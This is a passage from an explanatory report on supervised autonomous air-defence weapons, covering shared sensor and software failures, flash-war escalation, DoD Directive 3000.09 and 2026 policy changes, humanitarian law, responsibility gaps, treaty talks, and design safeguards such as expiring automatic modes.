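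The crew may still be able to limit the damage after those launches. In the earlier ship example, an interceptor launched as soon as the radar detects a target flies for about 21 seconds. If these interceptors fly for as long, an order to hold fire 20 seconds after the first launch could abort all four, the first about one second before it would hit.

Twenty seconds may also be optimistic. Scharre uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to show how slowly people can make sense of a complicated failure. Several automatic safety systems responded within 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with about 2,000 alarms, took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another had stuck open. A weapon firing every five seconds could launch 96 times in eight minutes, though it would probably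 run out of ammunition sooner.

A weapons crew has an easier task in one respect, because it can put the launchers on standby without knowing what has gone wrong. But if some of the reported missiles may be real, the crew needs some idea of the fault before it gives up its defence.

The damage also depends on how many targets a weapon can attack after one human decision. Scharre compares weapons that all attack radars and could use the same faulty sensor. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the pilot has chosen. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that crashes into its target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It is more likely than the HARM to come across a wrong target, and the operator may not be able to recall it, but it can hit only one. A reusable drone that fired missiles at radars without approval could keep attacking wrong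 targets until it ran out of missiles.

In 2018, Iron Dome responded to machine-gun fire with many launches, the best-known case of one error causing so many, though a soldier may have approved them. People also repeat wrong shots, as the Iranian operator who hit the Ukrainian airliner and the captain of USS Gettysburg did. Requiring approval for each shot therefore helps only if the person reconsiders before giving it.

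### Batteries that make the same mistake

A second battery's report is good evidence only if it could have been right when the first was wrong. In the example with 10,000 friendly tracks and ten missiles, a track that one battery labels a missile is real 49% of the time. Now suppose a second battery with the same error rates looks at the same sky:

| Second battery | Friendly tracks that both label as missiles | Missiles that both recognise | Chance that a track with both labels is a missile |
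|---|---|---|---|
| Makes its own, unrelated errors | 0.01 | 9.0 | 99.9% |
| Shares the cause of one in ten of the first battery's false alarms | 1.0 | 9.0 | 90% |
| Uses the same data and software | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

A commander sees two matching reports in all three cases. If she assumes the errors are unrelated, she will be almost certain the missile is real when the probability may be no better than 50%. Adding more batteries of the same kind would not help.

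Before the F/A-18 shoot-down, two batteries and their command centre all labelled a track as a missile. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Theodore Postol conjectured that interference between neighbouring radars may have created false targets, which the system then matched to real aircraft nearby. Hawley and Ding also blame the interference, but Postol's explanation is not an official finding.

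If Postol is right, adding batteries could make false tracks more common as well as more convincing. Two batteries form only one pair that could interfere, while ten form 45, though only batteries close enough to receive each other's signals would matter. John Pike, who directed the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together and had not trained for it.

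A person who approves a shot can also be a poor second check. Brookings, citing a 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, writes that the operator in the F/A-18 case approved Patriot's recommendation "without independent scrutiny". In Hawley's account, however, the officer did not mean to fire. If the operator did approve the shot after looking only at the machine's label, his approval added no new information.

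Better communications between air-defence systems can correct an error or reinforce it. A radar aircraft that has received a jet's IFF reply can give a battery new information. But a message from a neighbouring battery that has only copied the label "ballistic missile" adds no evidence, though it may look like confirmation. A useful network would therefore need to show where each label came from.

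#### The same software everywhere

Batteries can also fail together without exchanging any data, because they run the same programs. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. Even at the lower rates, it would have at least 2,000 to 10,000 errors, most of which would presumably never matter, and every aircraft with the same version would have the same ones.

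An error that matters can affect a whole group of identical systems at once. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters crossing the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Their onboard computer systems all shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The crossing was predictable, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. The case shows that identical military systems can fail together, but the F-22s did not fire at anyone, so it is not evidence that weapons have fired wrongly for this reason.

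A shared fault can make several batteries fire wrongly at once without raising the average number of mistakes. Suppose each of five batteries has a 1% chance of firing wrongly during an attack. The expected number that fire wrongly is 0.05, whether or not their faults are related. If the faults are unrelated, there is about a 5% chance that at least one battery fires wrongly and a one in ten billion chance that all five do. If the fault is fully shared, the chance that any battery fires wrongly falls to 1%, but when one does, all five do.

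Scharre argues that people provide some protection against such mass failures, because they may judge the same situation differently and thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. The battery that spared Nathan White's wingman supports this, since its officers questioned the kind of label that others had believed. But human errors are not independent either. The Army had trained all its Patriot crews to trust the system, so an unusual flight path could have misled many of them in the same way.

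### Errors that automation prevents

A machine doesn't get tired or frightened, so it can be more consistent than a crew that has been awake all night. Scharre accepts that autonomous systems may well outperform people in normal conditions, but he worries that they are brittle and can fail badly in conditions their designers did not expect.

Automation could prevent errors like the mistaken altitude reports on USS Vincennes. If a tired crew mislabels 1% of friendly tracks and a machine mislabels 0.1%, the machine makes 10 mistakes per 10,000 friendly tracks, compared with the crew's 100.

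Larry Lewis, who wrote the Center for Naval Analyses report, suggests another advantage. People often fire early because they fear for their own lives, but an uncrewed weapon can wait or move closer for a better look, since losing it kills nobody aboard. This would work well for a drone defending only itself, but less well for an air-defence battery, because the people it protects could die if it waits too long.

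Developers can also correct a software fault in every battery at once, whereas each new crew has to learn to avoid a common human error. That advantage depends on somebody treating the fault as urgent, which specialists did not do with Patriot's timing error in 1991.

Comparing crews and machines by their average error rate can be misleading. Suppose human crews shoot down three friendly aircraft a year, one at a time. An automatic system shoots down none for 19 years, then 20 in one afternoon in the 20th year. The machine averages one a year, a third of the crews' rate, so pilots are safer with it over the whole period. But an official who reviewed its record after 15 years would have found no errors, and a commander could lose the aircraft she needed most in a single battle.

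### Opposing weapons that react to each other

Suppose a weapon fires one shot by mistake, and automatic weapons on both sides fire two shots back for every shot from the other side. If each round of replies takes five seconds, the two sides fire 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 shots in 20 seconds. If people make the same decisions but take ten minutes over each round, the 31 shots take 40 minutes, which gives leaders some time to telephone each other.

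The exchange grows only if each shot provokes more than one reply on average. If each shot provokes an average of only half a reply, the exchange dies out after about two shots in total, however fast the weapons are.

Most supervised weapons are unlikely to set off such an exchange because they shoot at incoming objects, not at whoever launched them. When Patriot destroys a missile, no enemy weapon has to respond. A spiral would require weapons that attack automatically, or a defensive system that hit an enemy aircraft and led people to retaliate. Scharre worries about the first possibility. A country might send an armed autonomous drone to patrol a tense area because the drone could defend itself if the enemy jammed its communications. The drone could then start the fighting by attacking a real military target that nobody had intended to attack.

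The closest the 2003 war came to such a reaction was when an American F-16 attacked a Patriot radar that had locked onto it. A person decided to fire, and the exchange ended after one shot.

#### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, used a wargame to examine what might happen when both sides have autonomous weapons. Its 2020 report, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, describes the work as exploratory. The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had artificial intelligence and autonomous systems.

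Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could also cause escalation at machine speed. They had wondered whether robots might destroy only one another without anyone caring much. Instead, the fighting escalated until people died, and after the first deaths "it was a different game". Wong said the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage.

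The players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. A government therefore has a reason to choose automatic fire even when its crews have time to approve each shot. The enemy may mistake this signal for preparation for an attack, and the weapons may then fire when the government only wanted to look determined. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

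One game cannot show how likely any of this is. A recent article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, points out that wargames usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables. Players differ in background and state of mind, and a game gives them a strong bias towards action that real leaders do not have. Players with this bias may escalate whether or not they have autonomous weapons. To isolate the effect of machine speed, researchers would need to run the same crisis many times with and without it.

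Wong makes a more modest case for wargames. She cites Thomas Schelling, an economist who also worked on wargames at RAND, for the idea that people can't list things that haven't occurred to them. Playing a game can bring those things to mind. RAND recommended further games with other scenarios.

#### The "flash war" argument

Speaking to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre asked whether weapons could interact so fast that people would struggle to control them. He compared this to flash crashes, in which trading programs react to one another and share prices collapse before people can intervene. Regulators responded to flash crashes with circuit breakers, which stop trading in a share when its price moves too quickly. In a 2018 Foreign Policy article, excerpted by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2018), Scharre warned that battlefields have no such protection and that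 a "flash war" would be far worse than a crash.

In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird, who also contributed to RAND's wargame report, describes several ways this could happen. Fighting could move too fast for leaders to exchange messages or consider diplomacy. Fear of a sudden attack could lead one side to strike first, before any machine had fired. And if one side reduced its attacks to show restraint, enemy weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity might respond by advancing.

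Laird also imagines NATO sending swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. NATO might intend only to help expel an invading army from the Baltic states, while Moscow might fear that it was about to lose the ability to use its nuclear weapons. Piloted aircraft attacking the same targets could cause the same fear, but Laird argues that autonomous weapons would strengthen it, because Russia already sees American precision weapons as a threat to its nuclear forces.

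The comparison with markets is weaker for missiles. A trading program can place thousands of orders in a second, but a missile takes minutes to arrive and a launcher soon needs reloading. A faster computer does not shorten the missile's flight, so there may be little to gain from replying within milliseconds. The comparison is stronger for cyberattacks and for drones fighting at close range, where deciding can take longer than striking.

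CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that writing about flash wars focuses on the dangers of AI and neglects how it could help governments bargain in a crisis. Better analysis by AI might, for instance, help a government recognise that an attack was an accident, but only if the weapons left the government enough time to use that analysis.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that there is too little evidence to settle how AI affects the stability of nuclear deterrence. The danger could make governments more careful about what they automate. He thinks much depends on whether a country trusts its second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and let it retaliate. A country that trusts them has less reason to accept the risks of responding at machine speed.

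Horowitz also recalls a false alarm in 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged that the machine was wrong and reported a malfunction. Horowitz fears that a government that trusted an AI warning system completely might remove officers like Petrov, or that a future officer might be less willing to doubt the machine.

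Petrov's country could have retaliated even if he had been wrong. A ship that waits too long to fire at an incoming missile may not survive to retaliate, so its crew has a much stronger reason to choose automatic mode.

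## Law, policy and responsibility when nobody gave the order

U.S. policy accepts this reasoning for ships and bases. Supervised weapons that defend them against sudden or overwhelming attacks do not need the special approval that other autonomous weapons need under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The directive is an internal policy, not a statute, so the department can rewrite it or waive parts of it without asking Congress.

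### What Directive 3000.09 permits

The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but never defines "appropriate". In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, the U.S. mission to the United Nations called the vagueness deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the weapon's surroundings.

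An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military fields it. A supervised weapon can skip this review if it meets four conditions:

- It selects and engages "materiel targets", which means equipment and not people.
- It provides local defence.
- It intercepts time-critical or saturation attacks.
- It protects an installation with people in it, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people aboard.

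Under the directive, a weapon that fails one of these conditions must go to the three officials, but is not forbidden. Exempt weapons still need realistic testing, trained operators and a legal review, and commanders need specific approval to use them outside the exemption.

The limit to materiel targets does not protect people inside an aircraft, because an aircraft is equipment even when it is occupied. A system could fire automatically at an airliner and stay within that limit.

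A Patriot battery in automatic mode counts as autonomous under the directive, even though a person chose the mode and the type of target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks a "specific target group" that an operator selected, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A general class, such as all ballistic missiles, does not qualify.

The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It does not specify how much damage is unacceptable or how many seconds an operator should have. A vehicle protection system fires too fast for the crew to stop a single shot, so it meets the definition only if the damage from one wrong shot is acceptable.

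"Local defense" would also be an odd description of Golden Dome. The exemption covers networked defence, in which the weapon is away from the base it protects, so it might include a distant ground launcher. An interceptor in orbit, meant to stop missiles heading anywhere in the country, would probably need the senior review.

### How the 2012 and 2023 texts differ

Older copies of the directive still circulate. The U.S. Department of Defense issued the first version in November 2012, made administrative changes to it in May 2017, and replaced it with a new version in 2023.

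| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Name for supervised weapons | Human-supervised | Operator-supervised |
| Targets under the exemption | Any "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "Materiel targets" |
| What exempt weapons may defend | Manned installations and platforms | The same, now including networked defence, plus deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Lost links | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select new targets | No such clause |
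| Limits on an engagement | The time that commanders and operators intended | The intended time and area, and other relevant constraints |
| Operator's display | Understandable, with traceable feedback | Also makes clear what the operator must do and what the system will do |
| Waiver in urgent need | Cannot remove the legal review | No stated exception for the legal review |
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels" | Unchanged |

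Removing the lost-link clause changes less than it appears to. The clause never applied to supervised weapons. Under the 2023 definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon still engages only what an operator has selected, so a drone meant to search for new targets when its link fails is an autonomous weapon and needs the senior review unless an exemption covers it. But designers no longer have a plain statement of what the drone must not do.

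A deputy secretary can now waive the whole senior review, including its legal check. But the waiver does not affect a separate paragraph that requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of all these weapons.

The new exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels is a bigger change, because its wording does not require local defence or a time-critical or saturation attack. The conditions for automatic fire are therefore loosest where the fewest lives depend on it. As worded, the exemption could let a supervised weapon defend an empty patrol boat against a single slow drone without senior review, while the same weapon on a crewed boat would be exempt only against time-critical or saturation attacks.

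The change to the display rule addresses mode confusion. In the F/A-18 case, a display that met the 2023 rule would have shown the tactical director that readying the launchers would let the system fire.

### American policy in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days (by September 3) and to review it every year. The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but it does not settle whether the phrase about human judgment should stay. No updated directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the latest available.

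The wording matters more because the Pentagon does not want its suppliers to set limits. The Associated Press article *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) describes a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic sought a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. If he prevails, only the law and the department's own policies will limit how the military uses the technology.

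#### The targeting doctrine

In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says a chapter on the future describes moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

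This is a forecast and does not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also warns of moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This claim is hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis, unless the official did not count their older, rule-based software as AI.

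#### Counter-drone weapons and a new command

Hegseth signed a memorandum on September 28 to get counter-drone weapons to units faster. According to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and officials should grant interim approvals when tests show low or manageable risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. Under a corrected copy dated November 5, officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

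The deaths at Tower 22 show that inaction is a real risk. But an official who refuses a weapon now leaves a record of the danger he may have caused, and neither account mentions a similar record for an approval that leads to a wrong shot. The armed services also cannot repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. That is sensible if somebody notices the change, but the Army failed to notice one when it put Safeguard's logic into Patriot.

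The memorandum does not tell crews to use automatic fire. The department's press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, states that the rules on operational use remain the same. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

Two days after signing it, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to choose a commander by January 7, 2027, and to have the command partly working by October 1. Creating the command requires a law, although the planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress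 did not act. Congressional support appears weak, judging by the headline of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The command could greatly increase the number of autonomous weapons, but nothing announced so far gives it power over the firing rules.

#### Attempts to make the rules binding

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on June 10, would require operator supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safes for manual control, and records of how a system selected its targets. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could eventually supply some of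 the missing data on how often supervised weapons go wrong. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy.

Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. The draft bill would also give more work to the Pentagon's office of operational testing, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

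Existing policies do not always reach the people building the systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials in charge of 10 military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the 10 said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the sample is too small to represent the more than 300 under way. In February, the division that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its 10 posts.

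### Can a commander obey the law by choosing a mode?

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, applies to a weapon in automatic mode as it does to any other. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) outlines the main duties. Those who attack must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions counts defensive violence as an attack, so these duties also cover a battery shooting at an approaching aircraft. (The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as custom.)

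In automatic mode, nobody performs these duties for each target. The commander has to perform them in advance for every object the system might fire at while the mode is on.

#### Distinction

How well a commander can distinguish military targets from civilians before allowing automatic fire depends on the weapon's firing criteria. Nothing civilian normally flies like a ballistic missile, so a commander who allows automatic fire only at ballistic missiles has made the distinction correctly, although the computer may misclassify something else as one. Phalanx selects targets only by speed and direction, so the commander has to rely on there being no civilians nearby. A sentry gun's automatic setting is very hard to justify anywhere civilians might walk.

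A "weapons free" order can make the problem worse, because it lets crews fire when they are in doubt. Under the 1977 protocol, however, objects normally used for civilian purposes are presumed to be civilian when there is doubt.

The rule of distinction prohibits attacks on civilians. Allied pilots are combatants, so the rule did not cover the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003. Most documented accidents with automatic fire harmed or endangered the weapon's own side. Directive 3000.09 is broader, because its definition of an "unintended engagement" covers anyone commanders did not mean to attack.

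#### Proportionality

The proportionality rule weighs the civilian harm that an attacker expects as a side effect against the military advantage. In air defence, the side effect is mainly falling wreckage. A commander can reasonably decide beforehand that debris is better than letting a warhead hit a town. The answer is less obvious for a small drone that would hit an empty runway if left alone but might fall on houses if shot down. Iron Dome makes part of this comparison automatically, using only the values that people gave it.

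The UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. The commander of a supervised weapon can make some of these assessments in advance, as long as the situation stays close to what she expected.

#### Precaution

A commander also has to take feasible precautions, and choosing the mode is one of them. Suppose 40 airliners an hour pass within range of a battery, each carrying 150 people, and automatic mode adds a one-in-100,000 chance of shooting down each one. An hour in that mode causes an average of 40 × 150 ÷ 100,000 = 0.06 deaths. If automatic fire would save 20 more people in a saturation attack than waiting for human approval, it prevents more deaths than it causes when the chance of such an attack in that hour is above 0.06 ÷ 20, or 0.3%.

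After a credible warning the chance might be 5%, and automatic mode would be easy to justify. On a quiet night it might be 0.01%, and leaving the system in automatic mode would kill 30 times as many people as it saved. The law does not reduce the choice to this calculation, but the example shows why a commander has to keep reviewing the decision. She can also take other precautions that use no time during the attack. For example, Iran could have closed its airspace before Flight 752 took off.

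The protocol requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. An operator with a veto can do this only if she has time to find out. If she has 10 seconds and a check takes 15, the check is not feasible, and she has probably done nothing unlawful by letting the system fire. The harder question is whether the commander should have chosen a mode that left only 10 seconds. The commander may have had no better choice if a raid was under way, but did have one if the sky was quiet.

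### Who is responsible

The commander who authorises automatic mode decides what the system may fire at, where and for how long. She may have been careless if she had heard about false tracks and left the mode on anyway, but a war crime generally requires intent or something close to it. The doctrine of command responsibility doesn't fit well either. It holds a commander liable if she knew or should have known about crimes by her subordinates and failed to act, but a missile battery cannot commit a crime.

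Just Security gives an example from outside air defence. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, so the swarm searches for them one by one and makes an unlawful attack. It is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

An operator's share of responsibility should depend on what she could have noticed and done in the time she had. An operator who falls asleep should bear more of it than one who is still checking the track when the missile launches. The operator is easy to blame because she was the last person who could have stopped the shot, and the Army board reasoned this way when it recommended a reprimand over the F/A-18 shootdown.

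Designers decide much earlier how the weapon classifies objects and what the display shows, and they have far more time to think. But victims have little chance of holding them to account, at least in the United States. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, victims' relatives sued the U.S. government and companies that had worked on Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both claims because they arose from combat.

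A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces whichever firing mode they were using, even if no individual is found guilty. This makes its responsibility the simplest to establish. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

#### Does a gap remain?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon does. Its programmers cannot predict its choices, its commander does not control them, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because somebody must be answerable for deaths in war.

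The usual reply is that a person made the decision by choosing the mode. Someone who rigs a shotgun to fire when a barn door opens is responsible for whoever it shoots, even if he is asleep when it fires. Similarly, a captain who puts Phalanx in automatic mode has decided to let it fire at whatever meets its criteria.

The reply works better for supervised weapons than for the machines Sparrow had in mind. Patriot's criteria in 2003 were fixed rules that people had written, and testers already knew that the system sometimes mislabelled aircraft. Those who kept using automatic mode could therefore foresee that it might mislabel an aircraft, even if they couldn't foresee which one.

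The argument is less convincing when several people each made part of the decision. In the F/A-18 case, leaving the batteries in automatic mode and ordering the launchers ready each looked defensible, but together they were deadly. Someone may still be responsible for letting two harmless-looking orders lead to a launch, but that is a fault in how the unit was organised, which courts martial are poorly suited to handle.

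If a weapon took control without the crew choosing it, responsibility would move further back. For example, if a consent timer ran out and the system fired, the operator would not have chosen automatic fire. The important choice would be the decision to field a weapon designed to fire if the operator doesn't respond, which someone made perhaps ten years earlier and without thinking of anyone in particular.

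Somebody can usually be held responsible, but their fault often seems too small for the harm. Investigators can establish who is responsible only if they know who set the mode, when, and what that person had been told. The recording duty in the Senate draft would help, but it concerns the data and logic behind a target and may not cover the crew's reasons for choosing a mode.

### The treaty talks

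The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to write stricter limits into a treaty. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). In 2021, the Red Cross proposed that the other weapons be used only against targets that are military by nature, and only where no civilians are present. It also proposed limits on the duration, area and scale of their use, and enough human supervision for timely intervention.

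Automatic fire at incoming missiles over open sea would probably satisfy those conditions. A sentry gun in automatic mode would fall under the ban because it targets people. Patriot is harder to classify, because a ballistic missile is clearly a military object but cities have civilians in and above them. A strict reading of the rule about civilians could therefore prohibit automatic defence where it would save the most lives. Negotiators would have to decide whether the rule concerns civilians near the target or civilians anywhere within range.

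States have been discussing such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument before the convention's review conference in November 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua counts Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, though its forces are reportedly testing drones that choose targets.

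The United States has long argued that existing humanitarian law is adequate. That law applies to every weapon, but it has no specific rule about when a commander may choose automatic mode or how much time a supervisor must have, and the accidents depended on these details.

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that, according to diplomats, Russian objections to procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. The conference ended on November 21, after all-night negotiations, without a mandate for a binding treaty. It gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

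Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts can now draft a text, but the countries that opposed binding rules can oppose them again in 2028.

The Red Cross also pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. That is more than the 100 or so states seeking binding rules soon, partly because an "instrument" need not be binding.

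Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology site. Campaigners against landmines took that route in the 1990s and obtained a treaty in 1997 that the United States and Russia never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be much stricter than anything all the convention's members would accept, but it would not bind the countries that make Patriot, the S-400 and Iron Dome unless they signed it.

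## Design safeguards and what they cost

No law or policy sets how likely a track must be to be hostile before a weapon may fire at it. Designers and commanders in effect set that threshold when they choose the firing criteria and the mode. A safeguard that blocks wrong shots can also block correct ones. Around the time USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets in 2024 and shot one down, its strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. A ban on all firing would have saved the jet but let those four weapons through.

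### When firing is worth the risk

Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile. Let *W* be the number of people who die if the weapon fires at it wrongly, and *M* the number who die if nobody answers a real attack. On average, firing costs (1 − *p*) × *W* lives and holding fire costs *p* × *M*. Firing therefore costs fewer lives when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

Suppose that an unanswered missile would kill 40 people on a ship. If the track might instead be a friendly jet with two people aboard, the threshold is 2/42, or about 5%. If it might be an airliner carrying 290, the threshold is 290/330, or about 88%. (The 1% threshold for Patriot crews in 2003 came from the same formula, with *W* = 10 and *M* = 1,000.)

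The same figures show how many extra missiles a safeguard can let through and still be worth having. If the only friendly aircraft nearby are two-seat jets, a safeguard that lets one extra missile through must save more than 20 jets. If they are airliners, saving one justifies letting seven extra missiles through.

*M* should count only the deaths that firing would prevent. If the ship's close-in gun would stop half of the missiles anyway, *M* falls to 20, and the thresholds rise to 9% and 94%. The crew may also not know what kind of aircraft it would hit if the track isn't a missile. If a jet and an airliner are equally likely, *W* averages 146 and, with *M* at 40, the threshold is 78%.

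The formula assumes that the crew must decide now, although waiting is often better when there is time to learn more. It counts only immediate deaths, so it leaves out the danger that shooting down an airliner will widen a war, or that losing a ship will expose others. It also requires a value for *p*, which the label on a display doesn't provide. In the earlier base-rate examples, a track labelled as a missile had a 99% chance of being a missile in one setting and a 17% chance in another.

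The law does not allow a commander to decide by this calculation alone. Suppose that a track is either a missile that would kill 300 sailors or an airliner with 50 people aboard. A commander following the formula would fire if the chance of a missile were above 14%, and so would fire even if the track were 80% likely to be the airliner. The legal rule that doubtful objects count as civilian weighs against firing.

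The U.S. Department of Defense accepts some risk of wrongful engagements. Its Directive 3000.09 defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets".

### Limits on targets, area and time

Limiting automatic fire to certain types of target reduces the number of friendly aircraft the system might shoot at. The U.S. Army now does this with Patriot, whose crews typically reserve automatic mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. But crews must then handle all other targets themselves. If five cruise missiles arrive together and the operator has time to approve four shots, the fifth gets through. The limit also fails whenever the system mistakes an aircraft for one of the permitted types, as happened to the Tornado in 2003.

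A limit on area does not depend on the label, because the radar measures a track's position directly. For example, a commander could forbid automatic fire inside an air corridor. If 90% of the aircraft within range are in the corridor, the ban removes about 90% of the chances for an automatic wrong shot. But an enemy who learns where the corridor is can send missiles through it.

Since 2023, Directive 3000.09 has required limits on area as well as time. A weapon that cannot keep within them must stop or ask the operator. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the limits depend on what commanders intend, so a large area and a long period can still meet the rule.

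#### A mode that expires

A crew may switch to automatic mode for a raid and forget to switch back. Hawley and colleagues describe the switch as "trading control", a term from the automation researcher Thomas Sheridan, and say the main question is when to hand control over and when to take it back. Designers could decide in advance when the crew takes control back, using a timer that returns the system to semi-automatic mode after 15 minutes unless the crew renews automatic mode. This is the reverse of a consent timer, because the machine gets less authority if the operator does nothing.

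In the earlier example of a battery near a busy airport, automatic mode caused an average of 0.06 deaths an hour. If a raid lasts 20 minutes and the crew then mistakenly leaves the mode on for the rest of an eight-hour watch, the average toll is 0.48 deaths. With the timer, the crew renews the mode once and it ends after half an hour, which reduces the average toll to 0.03.

That saves 0.45 lives per forgotten watch, but the timer could cost many more if it expired at the wrong moment. With eight missiles approaching and time to approve only four shots, the crew would miss four, which at 40 lives each would kill 160 people. The timer would have to catch more than 350 forgotten watches to make up for that. It should therefore warn the crew before it expires, and should not expire while the system is tracking apparent missiles. (A steady supply of false tracks could then keep automatic mode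 running indefinitely.)

An automatic mode that expires unless the crew renews it appears to be only a proposal. The publicly known controls of Patriot and Aegis do not include one. Crews might also renew the mode out of habit, without asking whether they still need it.

### Displays and firing locks

A display that shows what the system will do next, as the 2023 directive requires, could have helped prevent the F/A-18 shoot-down. Before anyone readied a launcher, it might have shown the warning "Automatic mode is on. The system will fire at track 14."

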